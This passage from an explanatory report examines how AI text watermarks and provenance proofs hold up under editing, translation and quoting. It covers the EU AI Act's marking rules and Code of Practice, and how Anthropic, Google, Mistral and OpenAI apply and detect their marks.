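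Someone who extracted a chip's key could sign false statements about any text, and readers couldn't tell these from real ones until the manufacturer revoked the key. A zero-knowledge proof of the translation doesn't depend on a chip's key, although it still fails if someone steals the key used to sign the English original. Neither method shows that the translation is faithful.

### Leaving the proof out

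A quotable signature, a zero-knowledge proof and an attestation are all separate from the text they describe. If the student copies only the honeybee paragraph into an essay, nothing in the essay shows that a proof ever existed. A signature hidden in the choice of words, like the one described earlier, stays in any exact copy.

Someone can make an AI picture appear to come from a camera by displaying it on a screen and photographing it with a signing camera, as Datta and colleagues describe. The camera's signature is genuine, and any later proof that the newspaper only cropped the photograph is valid too. Software can look for signs of this, such as a focal length that doesn't suit the scene, but the researchers expect a continuing contest between people who forge pictures and people who try to detect them.

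A missing proof is informative only where people expect one. A photo agency could refuse pictures without proofs, and honest photographers would then have a reason to keep the proofs for theirs. This works because photographers benefit from showing that a camera took the picture.

Fewer people benefit from showing that a text came from an AI model. A clinic might want to prove that its leaflet quotes a chatbot's allergy advice accurately. Someone who has inserted a "not" into that advice has no reason to provide a proof. The chatbot's provider can publish the signed original, but that doesn't show that its model never wrote a version with the "not".

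## What do AI providers and the law now promise about edited content?

The European Union requires companies that supply AI systems to mark the systems' outputs, because few people gain anything by proving that a text came from an AI model. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, outputs, whether text, images, audio or video, must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Marking and detection must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the costs and the state of the art.

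The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret the law, and the Code of Practice, cited in the first section for its 200-token threshold, lists practical measures for complying with it. Signing the code is voluntary, and the Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply. Other companies have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate, and different authorities will judge this case by case.

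### Which AI edits need a mark?

An AI system that makes only minor changes to a text doesn't have to mark the result. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) counts grammar correction, formatting, light polishing and translation as minor. Summaries need a mark, and so do paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

The exemption for translation allows a marked AI text to become unmarked without anyone breaking the rules. If a translator runs the marked honeybee paragraph through an AI program, the Spanish version loses the English watermark, and the program's provider doesn't have to add a new one. Anthropic avoids this with its own models by marking translations anyway, but that also puts a mark the guidelines don't require on the essay that a woman wrote in Portuguese and had Claude translate.

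Article 50(2) does not cover source code, and the exemption can extend to comments in the code. The coding agent's `order_totals` function therefore needs no mark, even before the programmer refactors it. Anthropic still applies its watermark where a choice in the code is arbitrary, such as the wording of a comment.

The law also doesn't require a history of edits. Providers must make AI-generated or manipulated content distinguishable from other content, but the guidelines don't oblige them to record where content came from and what has changed since. Of the four questions in the first section, the law mainly addresses whether a model had some part in a text.

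### What the code means by robustness

The European Commission's code requires signatories' marking and detection together to "maintain intended performance levels under varying conditions", as far as technically feasible. The code names several kinds of alteration, and the table lists those that apply to text.

| Kind of alteration | Examples for text |
|---|---|
| Changes in place | Word substitution, lookalike letters, a new file format |
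| Changes that shift positions | Inserted or deleted characters, paraphrasing, translation cycles |
| Leaving the digital form | Printing, scanning and text recognition |
| Malicious behaviour | Copying, removing or modifying the mark, or regenerating the content |

The code's lists are open-ended, but they omit some of the hardest cases. They include translation cycles, which take a text into another language and back, but not one-way translation, such as a paragraph that stays in Spanish. They also omit quoting one sentence and merging a paragraph into a longer article.

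It sets no minimum detection rate either. Signatories have to measure error rates before and after alterations, on content of different lengths and kinds, but can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They must document the process and show it to the authorities on a reasoned request, but they don't have to publish the results.

For malicious changes, the test is whether the system can tell that someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where the content came from. An ordinary robust watermark does badly on this test because it can't reveal an inserted "not". That word misrepresents the source as well as the content, since it makes the provider appear to be the source of advice its model never gave. A second, fragile mark like the one Feng and colleagues designed would help, but the code doesn't require one.

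### One layer or two

Robustness under the code depends on all of a provider's marks together. A picture normally has two, signed metadata and a watermark, so one can make up for the loss of the other. The same applies to text in a container, such as a PDF, Word document or web page file.

Under the code, free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only the watermark, on the assumption that it can't carry metadata. Pasting text from a Word document into an email therefore removes the metadata, one of the document's two layers of marking. C2PA uses invisible characters to try to embed metadata in plain text, but this practice is disputed.

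Text below the 200-token threshold doesn't need even that, though the code expects the threshold to fall as methods improve.

Providers may also keep fingerprints or logs of their outputs, but the code attaches conditions that limit their use as evidence. Users must be able to control what a provider logs and how long it keeps the data, so a student could prevent the provider from creating the record her teacher would later want to search. The logs may cover only outputs, not prompts, so they can't be used to show that a person wrote a text the model merely corrected.

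### Who has to leave existing marks alone?

Signatories promise to do their best to preserve metadata marks on material that users put into their systems. They must also forbid users from intentionally removing these marks, although providers of open-source models need only advise against it. Providers may change metadata in good faith, for instance to keep it accurate after an edit. They may not offer or promote tools whose purpose is to get around the marks.

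The duty to preserve covers metadata, not watermarks. If a student asks Claude to paraphrase a paragraph from ChatGPT, Anthropic doesn't have to keep OpenAI's watermark. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, a second watermark often made the first undetectable. The paraphrase would still carry Claude's watermark, so a checker could learn that an AI was involved but might name the wrong company.

The code and the guidelines encourage online platforms to preserve marks but place no firm duty on them to do so. The law firm Slaughter and May finds that the code gives limited assurance about what happens to marks in a fragmented online environment. This criticism seems fair, since platforms that resize pictures already remove or break many manifests.

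Other laws are stricter on this point. From January 2027, California's AB 853 will forbid large platforms, to the extent technically feasible, from knowingly stripping provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. The law, passed in 2025, amends SB 942, which requires hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio but not in text. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, do cover text, and they forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels. But an editor who damages a watermark while improving a sentence isn't acting maliciously, so the rules don't protect a text's watermark from ordinary editing.

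### What the companies say about edits

Anthropic gives the most detailed account of how editing affects its text watermark, which is a version of SynthID-Text. The company expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word, and adds that it is debatable whether such a text is still AI-generated.

Google says in its documentation for the open-source version of SynthID-Text that the watermark is robust to cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but that detection scores can fall greatly after thorough rewriting or translation. Google doesn't promise that the hosted Gemini models behave exactly the same way.

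The table compares these statements with the code for the changes to the honeybee paragraph.

| Change | Named in the code? | Anthropic | Google, open-source version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied into an email | Not an alteration of the text | Mark travels with the text | – |
| Last three sentences cut | Only as deleted characters | Very short passages may show no mark | Robust to cropping |
| A dozen words changed | Yes | Mark probably survives | Robust to a few changed words |
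| Paraphrased | Yes | May show no mark | Robust if mild, much weaker if thorough |
| Translated into Spanish | Only there and back | May show no mark | Much weaker |
| One sentence quoted | No | Very short passages may show no mark | Robust to cropping, with no minimum length given |
| Merged into an article | No | May show no mark | – |

Mistral and OpenAI are less specific. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, published on 2 December 2026, warns that the detector can miss marked text, flag unmarked text, and may flag a whole document when AI wrote only part of it. It says detection works better on long passages where the model had more freedom. The announcement doesn't mention paraphrasing or translation.

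OpenAI came late to text marking. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), it said it had prioritized audio and visual content. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that watermarks can degrade, and its customer guidance, *EU AI Act*, warns that provenance signals may not survive edits. Both warnings cover provenance signals in general, so they don't specify which changes a text watermark should withstand.

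### Where the marks are switched on

Even an unedited text may have no mark, depending on the product and the settings.

Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Its help page now lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, including many that came out before August 2026. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks among likely words.

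Mistral marks everything its Vibe assistant writes, including text from other companies' models, except transcripts of speech and scanned documents. Marking is off by default for developers who use its models through the API or its Studio platform because, Mistral says, some of them may want a different marking system in their own products. Text from a Mistral model may therefore have no Mistral watermark simply because a developer didn't switch it on.

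OpenAI describes its text watermarking as a measure for ChatGPT users in the EU. Text that ChatGPT generates for users elsewhere, such as in Chile, may therefore carry no mark.

In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small European game asked whether text from the Gemini API was watermarked. An apparent staff member replied that it wasn't and that Google had no plans to watermark it. After checking with colleagues, they corrected this and said the text did carry a SynthID watermark. The developer couldn't have tested this because there was no public detector for Gemini text.

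| Company | Where it marks text | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and selected businesses |
| Mistral | Vibe always; API and Studio if switched on | Anyone, on a public page |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for users in the EU | Organisations it approves case by case |
| Google | Gemini, including its API | No public tool |

### How much "technically feasible" leaves open

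None of these statements gives a detection rate for edited text, the minimum length an edited text needs for reliable detection, or the rate at which the detector flags human writing. Mistral's paper on its watermark reports detection rates for whole responses, but not for paraphrases or excerpts.

Signatories should have such figures, because the code requires them to test their systems before release and regularly afterwards. Outsiders have to rely on independent experiments with much smaller models. In tests by Schäfer and colleagues, the SynthID-Text detector missed most paraphrased texts and nearly all translated ones. Commercial versions may do better or worse.

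Such a weak mark might be legal. The guidelines count a solution as feasible if a provider can implement it with currently available technology. They define the state of the art as accepted good practice, which needn't include research that is still experimental. A provider could therefore argue that it doesn't have to adopt SAMark, the semantic watermark that survived most paraphrases, because SAMark is new and makes generation far more expensive. The law lets providers take such costs into account.

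This defence is weaker for translated text. Mohamed and Gubri's STEAM, which translates a suspect text back before checking it, needs no change to the model and requires extra work only when someone asks for a check. Under the guidelines, feasibility doesn't depend on a particular company's resources, and providers have to keep adapting as methods improve. An authority could reasonably ask a large provider why it doesn't do something similar. But the code doesn't clearly cover one-way translation, and STEAM is recent research, so the provider might still win the argument.

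The phrase "intended performance levels" gives companies even more discretion. A company that intends to detect only text with light edits could meet its own target while missing most paraphrases. The code requires alignment with the state of the art, but without accepted benchmarks an authority has little to compare the company's results with.

### Shared detection by February 2027

A checker who doesn't know which model wrote a text currently has to try each company's detector. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, describes the same problem for pictures, which fact-checkers have to upload to one provider's system after another.

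Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can choose from four options:

- A standard access method lets one program send a query to the right detectors.
- A publicly readable signpost in the content shows which detector to use.
- Several companies run a joint detector that others can join.
- Another arrangement achieves a comparable result.

A signpost is harder to embed in text than in an image, because in text it would have to use some of the same word choices as the main watermark, and the code forbids solutions that make other watermarks less robust. A standard access method avoids this problem, but it could still involve sending each text to many detectors. Each detector adds another chance of a false match, which a shared service would have to correct for.

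Under the code, a company that replaces its detector must also ensure the new one still recognises older marks, and a company that closes must give its detector to the authorities. A court could then check a text from several years ago, even if the provider had deleted its logs.

### Marks on human writing

People often object that a watermark can make a person's own writing look like a machine's. Anthropic replies that proofreading may leave too few marked words to detect, but that doesn't address translations.

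It would help if detectors reported how much of a text AI generated or changed, and where. The code allows this but doesn't require it. An early draft would have required publishers to distinguish between "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content in their visible labels. The final version dropped that requirement, though it offers optional icons that make a similar distinction.

Publishers must visibly label AI text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore print the honeybee article without a label after an editor has checked it. The pasted paragraph still contains the watermark, which readers can't see, because the provider's duty to mark its outputs doesn't end when a person edits them. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that Claude's users can't turn the watermark off.

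Google signed the EU's code of practice, but fears that overlapping labels and legal notices will make it harder for people to get clear information (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

### Detectors that most people can't use

A school may qualify for access to Claude's text detector as an educational organisation, but a student it accuses of using Claude can't run the detector herself. Neither can a writer whose publisher has access. This imbalance is serious because a false positive harms the person who can't check the result.

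The code permits such restrictions because watermark detection in free-form text is less reliable and its results may mislead people who don't know how to interpret them. Security is another argument for the restrictions, since Milis and colleagues found that even a detector that answers only yes or no can help someone remove a mark. The code treats the restrictions as temporary, lasting until more robust detectors become standard.

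Anyone who runs a check must also be able to download a signed result with a hash of the text, the time and the name of the detector. If the school shares that file, the student can confirm that the school tested her essay and not an altered copy, but the file doesn't show whether the detector was right.

Google's position is harder to defend. Under the guidelines, marking without available detection doesn't meet the law's requirements. According to the later reply in the forum thread, a text detector for Google Cloud was still in development and had no release date. The code would allow Google to limit access to verified experts, and authorities may have private access that the reply didn't mention. But the game developer still can't check his product's text, even though he remains responsible for its compliance.

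### What a watermark reveals about its user

Users also worry that a mark could identify them. Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key can identify a person, an organisation or a conversation. This is in line with the guidelines, under which providers should not process information about who created the content.

Checking a text carries a privacy risk because the checker may have to upload a confidential document. Under the code, a provider may use the text only for detection, apart from narrow exceptions such as security, and must delete it immediately afterwards. The code also encourages methods that need only a derivative that doesn't reveal the text's meaning.

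These safeguards depend on rules and company policy, not on the technique. A provider could give each customer a separate key so that a match would point to that customer. A reader of the marked text couldn't tell that it had done so.
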